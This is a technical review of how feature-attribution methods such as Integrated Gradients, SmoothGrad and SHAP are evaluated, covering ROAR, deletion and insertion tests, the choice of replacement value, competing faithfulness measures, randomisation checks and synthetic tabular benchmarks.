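
Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and concluded that this barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed attributions with squared ones. ROAR scores squared attributions better because they have no negative values to leak information, and this made ROAR look better at distinguishing methods.

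### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Full retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one under study. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the original network and adjust only its classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. They use 10% of the training images and a tenth of the usual epochs, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining.

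They fine-tune once on images that keep the highest attributions, and once on images that lose the largest attributions regardless of sign. A good method should give high accuracy in the first case and low accuracy in the second. They repeat this at nine levels, from 10% to 90% of pixels removed, and compute

accuracy gap = 0.1 × Σ (accuracy with the top pixels kept − accuracy with the top pixels removed)

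where the sum runs over the nine levels. A gap of 21.50 means an average difference of about 24 percentage points, and random rankings have a gap of zero. Cai and colleagues report these gaps:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
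| Gradient times Input | – | – | – | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | – | – | – | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | – | – | – | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients performed best on all three small datasets and did well on ResNet50, but almost failed on SwinT. SwinT is a transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. The smoothed version, which adds noise to the points along the line from the reference input to the actual input, did equally well on both networks.

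The gap's advantage over ROAR alone is that smoothness by itself should add little to a map's score, because keeping or removing the top pixels of a smooth random map would damage the images about equally. A map that always highlights the centre could still score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there, and random rankings don't control for that.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) had already used a similar difference, ranking pixels by the size of the logit's derivative and fully retraining the model. Sensitivity analysis passed this test on a small network for recognizing house numbers, but it could fail badly on other ordinary networks. It passed consistently on networks trained to resist small alterations designed to cause errors, known as adversarial changes.

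To look for a cause, Shah and colleagues made images with a digit in one half and an uninformative patch in the other, placed in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. They explain that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Such a gradient may correctly describe how the network's output responds to changes in the pixels but still be a poor guide to which pixels carry the information in that image.

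### How the test favours Integrated Gradients

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to outperform SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to outperform the plain gradient, because of their theoretical properties. They then cite this ranking as support for the new test. But if Integrated Gradients ranking first is part of the reason to trust the test, that result can't also be independent evidence for the method. They also blame the test when Integrated Gradients does poorly under ROAR, but blame the method when it does poorly on SwinT. The argument about negative attributions doesn't depend on the expected ranking, so the circularity doesn't affect it.

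A more concrete problem is that the test replaces pixels with the same value that Integrated Gradients uses as its reference input. If a pixel already has that value, Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of zero, and replacing it changes nothing. Both the method and the test therefore make such pixels look unimportant, whatever the network does.

The effect is easiest to see on MNIST, where most of each image is black background. Removing the 90% of pixels with the largest Integrated Gradients attributions left accuracy at 11.35% in all five repetitions. This is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network was almost certainly predicting "one" for every image because the images were blank. If black is the reference, background pixels get zero attribution and every digit pixel ranks above them. Removing the brightest pixels would erase the digits just as well. Part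 of the 72.48 therefore reflects the method's ability to separate the digit from the background rather than to identify which strokes the network uses.

The effect should be smaller in photographs, because few of their pixels exactly match the replacement value. Even so, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value raised the gradient's gap on ResNet50 from 2.84 to 13.04, more than halfway to the gap for Integrated Gradients.

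Another disadvantage of the plain gradient in this test is that keeping the pixels with the highest derivatives does not necessarily keep the evidence for the class. A positive derivative means that raising a pixel's value would raise the score, but if the pixel is below the replacement value, its actual value may give a lower score than the replacement would.

Cai and colleagues defend the shared value by arguing that an attribution makes sense only relative to its reference. Sharing the value is reasonable for judging whether Integrated Gradients measures contributions correctly, but it makes the comparison unfair to methods that use a different reference or none.

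*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes another way to limit the leak of class information through the gaps, which is to fine-tune the network on randomly damaged images, without using any attribution. The network gets used to missing pixels but can't learn which gaps go with which class. In the test by Cai and colleagues, the head is fine-tuned on images with the gaps chosen by attribution, though it is less able to exploit them than a fully retrained network. This leak could explain some of smoothed Integrated Gradients' lead when the top pixels are kept, as in Rong and colleagues' experiment. But the method also did well when those pixels were removed, where a leak would have hurt its score.

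### The collapse on SwinT

Integrated Gradients achieved little on SwinT. With 40% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 57.4% when its top-ranked pixels were kept, 54.9% when they were removed, and 51.6% when pixels were removed at random. Removing the pixels it ranked as most important did less harm than removing pixels at random. Smoothed Integrated Gradients gave 69.3% when its top pixels were kept and 38.5% when they were removed.

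One of the two causes Cai and colleagues suggest is a long plateau on the line from the reference input, where the score hardly changes and most of the gradients carry little information. They point out that Gradient times Input, which uses only the gradient at the end of the line, had a similarly low gap. The similarity is weak evidence, because two methods can both be close to random for different reasons.

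Completeness also limits the explanation. An exact integral includes the steep part of the line, however short. A sum over evenly spaced points can miss it, but the usual check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline would normally reveal this.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) offers another explanation, which could also account for a plateau. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. Doubling all of a layer's inputs barely changes its output, so the gradient multiplied by the input is close to zero. If such a layer came first in a network, brightening an image from black would change the score abruptly at the start and hardly at all afterwards. Real networks have other layers and constant offsets that soften the jump. The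 high gap for Expected Gradients, 15.59, fits this account, because its lines start from real images instead of a blank one.

Mehri and colleagues propose a correction that changes how gradients pass through these layers but leaves the predictions unchanged. On a different transformer, ViT-B, it raised the score of Gradient times Input from 34.4 to 38.6 in an ImageNet deletion test where higher is better. On bone X-rays, it lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6, despite the paper's claim of universal improvement. Without the correction, Integrated Gradients scored 35.4 on ImageNet, compared with 26.5 for a random ranking. Integrated Gradients was therefore clearly better than random on that transformer, although the test was different.

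Noisy gradients are a simpler explanation. Averaging over noise raised the plain gradient's gap on SwinT from −5.02 to 14.43. The plain gradient uses no reference input and no line, so smoothing must be correcting something other than a fault in the line. The same correction may account for much of the improvement in Integrated Gradients.

The network's design may matter too. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. They report that gradient-based methods, which include Integrated Gradients, did worse on Swin transformers such as SwinT. They attribute the decline to the way these networks compute attention within small windows of the image. Cai and colleagues tested only one transformer on one dataset, so we can't tell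 whether the transformer's architecture or its training caused their result.

### Cancellation and the limits of averaging

The second cause that Cai and colleagues suggest is cancellation between features. Their example is the score

f(x1, x2) = (x1 − x2)²

at the input (1, 1), with zeros as the reference. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although changing either one alone would change the score. They propose averaging over several paths between the reference and the input, and argue that smoothed Integrated Gradients succeeds because it does this implicitly.

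Averaging can't fix this example. The score is zero at both the reference and the input, so completeness requires the two attributions to add up to zero. The features are interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry requires their attributions to be equal, and both must therefore be zero.

Following the paths one at a time gives the same answer. If feature 1 rises first, the score goes from 0 to 1 and then back to 0, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets −1. If feature 2 rises first, the attributions swap. Each feature's average over the two paths is zero, which is also its Shapley value. Giving one path more weight would produce nonzero attributions, but only by favouring one of two identical features.

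Adding noise doesn't help either. The derivative for feature 1 is 2(x1 − x2), which is zero everywhere on the straight line. If the noise moves a point by ε1 and ε2, the derivative becomes 2(ε1 − ε2), which averages to zero. With few samples, the average would leave a random remainder with opposite signs for the two features, but this would come from the noise, not the model. Squaring the derivatives before averaging would give both features a positive value, but the attributions would no longer satisfy completeness.

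Occlusion detects the interaction because its attributions don't have to satisfy completeness. Setting either feature to zero raises the score from 0 to 1, so each feature gets an attribution of −1. These values correctly show that each feature lowers the score when the other is present, but they add up to −2 even though the input and the reference have the same score. Cancellation may still weaken Integrated Gradients on SwinT, where the attributions of a confident prediction need not add up to zero, but this example can't explain why smoothing helps.

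## How the replacement value and the test change the ranking

Every deletion or insertion test needs a replacement value, and changing that value can change which method ranks first. Cai and colleagues replaced removed pixels with the same value that Integrated Gradients used as its reference input, which helped that method. Changing the measure of faithfulness can also change which method ranks first.

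### A linear model with three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a model computes the logit

s(x) = 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3

which is 6.3 for this image. Replacing pixel i with the value r lowers the logit by the pixel's weight times (xi − r). If r is black, the three drops are 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8, so the logit falls fastest when pixel 1 goes first. If r is mid-grey, or 0.5, the drops are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and pixel 3 should go first. The areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, reverse accordingly:

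| Order of removal | Area with black | Area with mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.95 | 5.53 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3.35 | 5.27 |

Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley sampling give exactly these drops as attributions if they also use r. Each of these methods therefore gets the best possible result if it uses the same replacement value as the test, but can come last if it uses a different one. Gradient times Input is guaranteed the best result only if the test uses zero. Sensitivity analysis gives (4, 3, 2) whatever value the test uses, and it does well with black only because of the brightnesses in this image.

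Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models in general, the best order for removing pixels depends on the replacement value. When removed pixels are set to zero, the best methods are Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's score over randomly masked copies of the image. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the best order depends only on the model's weights, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad perform best.

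That conclusion is backwards. The noise adds 0.5 to a pixel on average, which raises the logit by half the pixel's weight, so replacing the pixels with the smallest weights first keeps the logit lowest. In the example, following the gradient from high to low would be the worst order. The error doesn't affect the main point, because the best order still changes with the replacement.

### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

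Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional network ResNet50V2. They tracked the logit and tried 11 ways of replacing pixels:

- a single colour, which was zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the photograph's own mean colour, or its pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
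- a version of the photograph with the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

The deletion ranking varied greatly between replacements, and it was just as unreliable on a vision transformer tested with nine replacements. Picard and colleagues chart the changes in rank but give no summary number, such as the average number of places a method moved. Their list of replacements also omits the blurred canvas that Petsiuk and colleagues chose for the original insertion test.

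The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet and somewhat less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. About 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement values, so methods do best when they quickly restore something the network can recognise. The same methods may do this with any replacement value, which would keep the ranking steady even if it were wrong.

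In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) seem to have found the opposite, concluding that different replacements mostly provide redundant information. They compared 14 methods on eight datasets and replaced pixels with the dataset mean, blurred pixels or random values. On ImageNet, the deletion scores for different replacements had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, the correlation was 0.89 between the mean and blurring, but only 0.54 and 0.60 between random values and the other two replacements.

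However, Gevaert and colleagues correlated the scores across images for each method separately, then averaged over the methods. This shows whether the images that give a method a good score with one replacement also do so with another, but not whether the methods keep their order. If switching to random values improved one method's score by the same amount on every image, that method could move from last place to first while every correlation stayed at 1. They also removed at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test, which keeps the images closer to the training data. The two studies are therefore compatible.

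### Attempts to remove the dependence

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the ranking still changed with the replacement. They suspect that the earlier study found stability because its replacements removed little information. The three-pixel model shows why subtraction may not help. With black, the difference is 0.40 for the order 1, 2, 3 and −0.40 for the reverse. With mid-grey, it is −0.27 and 0.27. Both tests favour the same order for a given replacement, so subtracting one score from the other does not stop the favoured order from reversing between black and mid-grey.

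Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model replaces the removed pixels with realistic content. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, but when the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. When the test removes the dog, the model adds snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for a husky. In another of their examples, two very different sets of removed pixels, one of them random, led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so a deletion test would give both the same score.

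Their remedy is to make one artificial image for each network and take all replacement pixels from it. They fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset, then adjust the position of each frequency's pattern until the outputs of the second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The final layer's output then depends almost entirely on its constant offsets. This image removed information more efficiently than the other replacements, as measured by the fall in the logits, and kept the altered photographs closer to the training data.

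Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. They also expect the image to be familiar to the network because it comes from the network's own weights, but images that fool networks can be made from those weights too. The measured distance is better evidence of familiarity. More seriously, they don't show that the resulting rankings are correct, which would require a model with known attributions. Each network also gets a different image, so scores from two networks aren't directly comparable. Integrated Gradients could use the same image as its reference input, which would restore the advantage it gets from sharing a value with the test.

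Despite these problems, researchers still use deletion and insertion widely, and some now build methods around them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce attributions by optimising the two scores. It calls this approach free of heuristic assumptions about the data or the model's behaviour, but the choice of replacement value is such an assumption. A good result on the same tests would mainly show that the training worked.

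### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Measures of faithfulness can also disagree when the replacement value stays the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this with three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the score:

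infidelity = average of (Σi φi·Ii − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φi is the attribution of feature i, and I is a list of the amounts subtracted from the features, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. A lower score is better.

The other two measures, from DeYoung and colleagues in 2020, ignore the sizes of the attributions. They use only a selected set of features R, usually the few with the highest attributions:

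sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In both metrics, s is the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, because the selected features alone should support the prediction, and comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those features should lower s.

Even infidelity by itself can rank different methods first, depending on which input changes the tester chooses. The table shows this for the logit of the four-feature classifier, with zeros as replacement values. Infidelity's formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change in that feature, so each contribution must first be divided by the distance its feature moves. This division halves the attribution of feature 3 and turns Gradient times Input back into the gradient.

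| Method | Infidelity when one random feature goes to zero | Infidelity when all four go to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis and Gradient times Input | 1 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.63 | 0 |

As with Sensitivity-n, occlusion scores perfectly by construction when single features are changed, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do when all four are changed together. Sarpong and Commey give the general rule behind this, which Yeh and colleagues proved. For any distribution of feature changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the score changes to the feature changes. A method that uses the same perturbations as the test therefore has the same kind of advantage as one that uses the same replacement value.

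Shanklin and colleagues use another model with four features to make all three measures disagree. Every feature is 1, and removing it sets it to 0. The full input has a score of 20, which can be divided by 20 to read it as a probability. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The score with just two features left is:

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
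| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |

They compare three attributions, selecting the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity uses the removal of one random feature:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
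| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves almost none of the score. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the most, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most. A doctor deciding which one blood value to measure again would want the first attribution, while someone looking for two values that support the prediction by themselves would want the second.

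This problem also occurs with models that weren't invented for a test. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study in which a method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. Gevaert and colleagues found mostly low correlations between measures on real images.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in a common form rather than looking for one correct measure. The form has three parts: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because a list of numbers can be a prediction of score changes, a ranking or a way to select features, and nothing in the list determines which. They recommend choosing a measure based on what people will use the explanation for, then reporting the choice and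 the reason for it.

American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice giving the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the reference input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short. An example in the regulator's official guidance supports this by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed.

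It is harder to decide how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values give 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

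Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but leave out redundant factors, such as features 1 and 2 of the four-feature classifier. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, so their framework shows what a lender has to justify but does not always provide the answer.

Their argument works well for measures that answer different questions. It helps less when two tests disagree because a network's output changes erratically in response to grey squares, since knowing the purpose of an explanation doesn't make those changes meaningful.

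### The randomisation check

An older check avoids replacement values by altering the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. In their medical example, an explanation that stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses of CT scans hasn't explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

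The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values during backpropagation, failed. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input gave a mixed result. The rank correlation of their signed attributions dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape persists regardless of the weights, especially on handwritten digits with a background of zeros. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as passing, which is true only if the attributions are compared with their signs.

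Many researchers later used the randomization check to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed why that is a mistake. One common measure of similarity between heatmaps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for two independent maps of random noise, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the check.

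Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomised upper layers can't respond to it either, so the lake should get no attribution before or after randomisation. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry signals around each block of layers. When they randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the new logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so one would expect similar heatmaps.

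In the paper's occlusion test, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its result on the randomisation check. The test replaced patches with blurred ones and measured the class probability. Another replacement might have changed the ranking, so the result doesn't prove that Guided Backprop is more faithful.

The test's outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in the trained network and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed. The study still accepts that an explanation should depend on the model. The test can reject methods that ignore the model on a given task, but passing it is only weak evidence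 that a method is faithful.

### What a benchmark has to state

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a reference input is a fault only if a study conceals its choice or presents the result as the only correct one. The same standard suits replacement values and measures. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which includes the score, the reference input, the number of samples and the known weaknesses of the method. To interpret a ranking of methods, readers also need details of the test:

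- **The score and the signs.** The benchmark should state whether it tracks the logit or the probability, and whether it ranks signed or absolute attributions.
- **The replacement value.** It should identify every method that shares this value. Repeating the test with a value that no method uses would show how much of a method's lead comes from sharing.
- **The changes to the input.** For infidelity, this means the distribution of changes. For the other measures, it means how many features the test removes or keeps, and whether it removes single pixels or whole patches.
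- **The question.** A measure of whether a few features are enough for a prediction shouldn't be the basis for claims about the effect of changing one of them.
- **The controls.** Gevaert and colleagues suggest a random attribution or an edge detector. An edge detector is the more demanding control for photographs, because it produces plausible heatmaps without using the model.
- **The variation between images.** An average can hide the fact that the winner changes from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting the share of images on which one method beats another.

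Gevaert and colleagues also suggest selecting the measures with a small pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 images and dropped every measure whose rankings agreed across images at a level below 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This removes noisy measures but can't detect biased ones, since a measure that always favours the method sharing its replacement value would be very consistent.

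## Tabular benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid choosing a replacement value by generating a table from a formula. They then know which columns determine the label, and they can compare each attribution with an answer worked out from the formula. The weakness of this approach is that an attribution describes the network trained on the data, not the formula that generated the data.

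### Three synthetic tasks

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables of 5,000 rows and 20 columns, with three classes. Each class has its own score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some random noise. The scores depend on the columns in three ways:

- In the linear task, each score is a weighted sum of the first five columns.
- In the sparse nonlinear task, the scores are sin(x1) + x2², x3·x4 + x5, and cos(x1 + x2) + x4².
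- In the interaction task, the scores are x1·x2 + x3, x4·x5 + x6, and x1·x4 + x2·x5.

The other 14 or 15 columns are random numbers unrelated to the label. For each task, Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on 80% of the rows. The networks classified 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% of the remaining rows correctly.

The constructed answer for a row takes the formula of its class, multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from the mean, and drops the sign. Katakam compared this with attributions of the network's logit on the correctly classified test rows. The table shows the average rank correlation over four random seeds:

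| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 s |
| Gradient times Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 s |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 15 s |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02 to 0.1 s |

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, so it does well when the formula is linear and poorly otherwise. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, averages the products of pairs of derivatives over the training set, which gives a 20-by-20 matrix, and keeps only the matrix's strongest directions. It then multiplies each row's gradient by this reduced matrix, which removes whatever is peculiar to that row's gradient, and applies Gradient times Input.

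"SHAP" here means DeepSHAP with 200 training rows as references, so the benchmark provides little evidence about Shapley sampling. DeepSHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients may come from averaging over those references rather than from Shapley values, because Integrated Gradients used only the training mean. Expected Gradients, which also averages over references, would have been a useful control.

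### Problems with the constructed answer

The correlations look low partly because none of these methods could have reached 1. In the linear task, the constructed answer gives exactly zero to 15 columns, so they tie, but a trained network almost always gives each column a slightly different attribution. With the usual treatment of ties, a method that orders the five real features perfectly and ranks the rest below them gets a correlation of 0.76. In the sparse task, each formula uses only two or three columns, so the maximum drops to 0.52 or 0.62, depending on the class. SHAP's fall from 0.642 to 0.511 is therefore not evidence that it performs worse on nonlinear formulas.

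A more serious problem is that the constructed answer is Gradient times Input applied to the formula instead of the network. Consider the score x1·x2 + x3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0.8, with feature means of zero. The constructed answer is (1, 1, 0.8), which counts the product twice and ranks feature 3 last. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and rank feature 3 first. Both answers would count as wrong on the benchmark even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

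If the network's derivatives had equalled the formula's, Gradient times Input would have matched the constructed answer exactly. It did worse than SHAP on every task, so the derivatives must differ. Because Gradient times Input uses the network's derivatives unchanged, its result of 0.431 on the interaction task measures how far the network is from the formula, not how far the attribution is from the network.

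The labels also don't determine the class scores. Suppose a column in the linear task has a weight of 1.5 for all three classes. It shifts all three scores equally and never changes which one is highest, so a network doesn't need it to predict the label. The constructed answer still gives it an attribution of 1.5 times its distance from the mean. Katakam's random weights are rarely equal across classes, but the part they share has the same effect.

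The networks also learned things that aren't in the formulas. Katakam reports that they reached 100% accuracy on the training rows and concludes that the remaining test errors are irreducible label noise. But if the columns are independent and normally distributed, a classifier that applied the formulas would get about 88% of the interaction task right, more than the network's 84%. More than a tenth of the training labels contradict the formulas because of the noise, but the network still fitted them. It must have memorised those rows, and the unrelated columns make rows easy to tell apart.

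This undermines another of Katakam's measures, the share of the attribution that goes to unrelated columns. On the interaction task, that share was 40% for AGOP-IxG, 50% for SHAP, 53% for Integrated Gradients and 54% for Gradient times Input. Katakam treats a lower share as better, but concedes that the network may have used those columns on misclassified rows. It may also have used them on correctly classified rows. A filter that removes the peculiarities of single rows may remove what the network memorised, so AGOP-IxG's lower share suggests that it recovers the formula well, but doesn't show that it is faithful to the network.

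Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a related objection to an older benchmark that derives importance from the formula's weights, because a feature's contribution in a nonlinear formula varies from row to row. They instead intervene on a feature and estimate its marginal contribution, although a benchmark built this way may favour occlusion.

### Retraining on income and credit records

Katakam also ran ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the network, on two real tables. Adult Income has 45,222 usable rows and 104 columns, and its label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Credit Card Default has 30,000 rows and 23 columns. Katakam averaged the attributions over all rows into one ranking per method, then replaced the top 5% to 50% of columns with their means. Every row loses the same columns, so the pattern of gaps can't reveal the label as it can in images.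 The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The methods differ by at most 0.007 on the first table and 0.009 on the second. Katakam concludes that all five identify comparably important features. But the experiment had no random ranking as a control, so the similar results could also mean the test doesn't separate good rankings from bad ones.

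That is very likely on the credit table. About 22% of the customers in this widely used table default, so a model that always predicts "no default" is right about 78% of the time. Katakam's network was right 77.4% of the time with all its columns. Always predicting "no default" would give an area of about 0.39, higher than any of the five results. The retrained networks were less accurate than that, so their accuracy reflects overfitting more than which information they had lost.

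The test can detect slightly more on the income table. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full network was 81.5% accurate and that the larger class makes up 76% of the rows. The area would be 0.4075 if removal did not reduce accuracy, and 0.38 if removal made the network always predict the larger class. The gap of 0.0065 between Integrated Gradients and AGOP-IxG is about a quarter of that range and several times the variation between seeds, so the difference is real. The method that won the synthetic tasks ranks last here.

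Accuracy on the income table briefly rose to about 82% when the networks were retrained without the top 5% or 10% of columns. Katakam attributes this to the networks switching to correlated columns. That would explain why accuracy didn't fall, but overfitting better explains why it rose. Some of the redundancy among columns comes from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. The columns for one variable add up to 1, so if one is removed, the others still determine its value.

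### Scaling and encoding

How a table is coded also directly affects the attributions. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this with simulated data in which the outcome is a sum of one effect per feature. They trained 200 networks for each setting and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test rows.

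The plain gradient failed in every setting. It is bound to fail on linear effects, because the derivative is the same in every row while the contribution varies with the feature's value. Gradient times Input did nearly as well as the best methods on linear effects but much worse on nonlinear ones, particularly when the columns weren't centred on zero. Integrated Gradients had a similar weakness with a reference of zeros. Using the column means as the reference fixed this and made it almost indistinguishable from DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients.

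An example shows why the reference input matters for categories. Suppose four equally common blood groups have effects of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 on the score. One-hot encoding uses four columns with these effects as weights. Dummy encoding leaves out the first column, so a linear model has an offset of −1 and weights of 2/3, 4/3 and 2. The predictions are identical, but the attributions, summed over the columns, are not:

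| Encoding | Reference input | First blood group | Fourth blood group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | Zeros | −1 | 1 |
| Dummy | Zeros | 0 | 2 |
| One-hot | Column means | −1 | 1 |
| Dummy | Column means | −1 | 1 |

With a baseline of zeros, the dummy encoding implicitly makes the first blood group the reference. A baseline of column means avoids this, but it describes a person who is a quarter of each blood group. This isn't a problem for a linear model, but a neural network wasn't trained on such inputs, and Integrated Gradients evaluates it at many of them. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) therefore replaces the straight line from the baseline to the patient with draws of real values from each column, which gradually narrow to the patient's own value. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to a category is undefined for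 networks that look up the category in a stored list instead of computing with its number.

Koenen and Wright also tried label encoding, which numbers the categories in a single column. It often made the zero-reference methods worse. In their simulation, the effects rise evenly from one category to the next, so if the numbers follow the same order, the category becomes an ordinary linear feature. A real category such as blood group has no such order and would probably be harder.

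The ranking changed when the task was to separate the features that matter from those that don't. Only ten of the 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright counted how many of those ten had one of the ten largest attributions in each row. The plain gradient was now nearly perfect for linear effects and categories, while Integrated Gradients with the column means as its baseline did markedly worse. Integrated Gradients gives even an important feature an attribution near zero when its value is close to the mean, whereas the gradient doesn't depend on how far the value is from the mean. One version of DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall.

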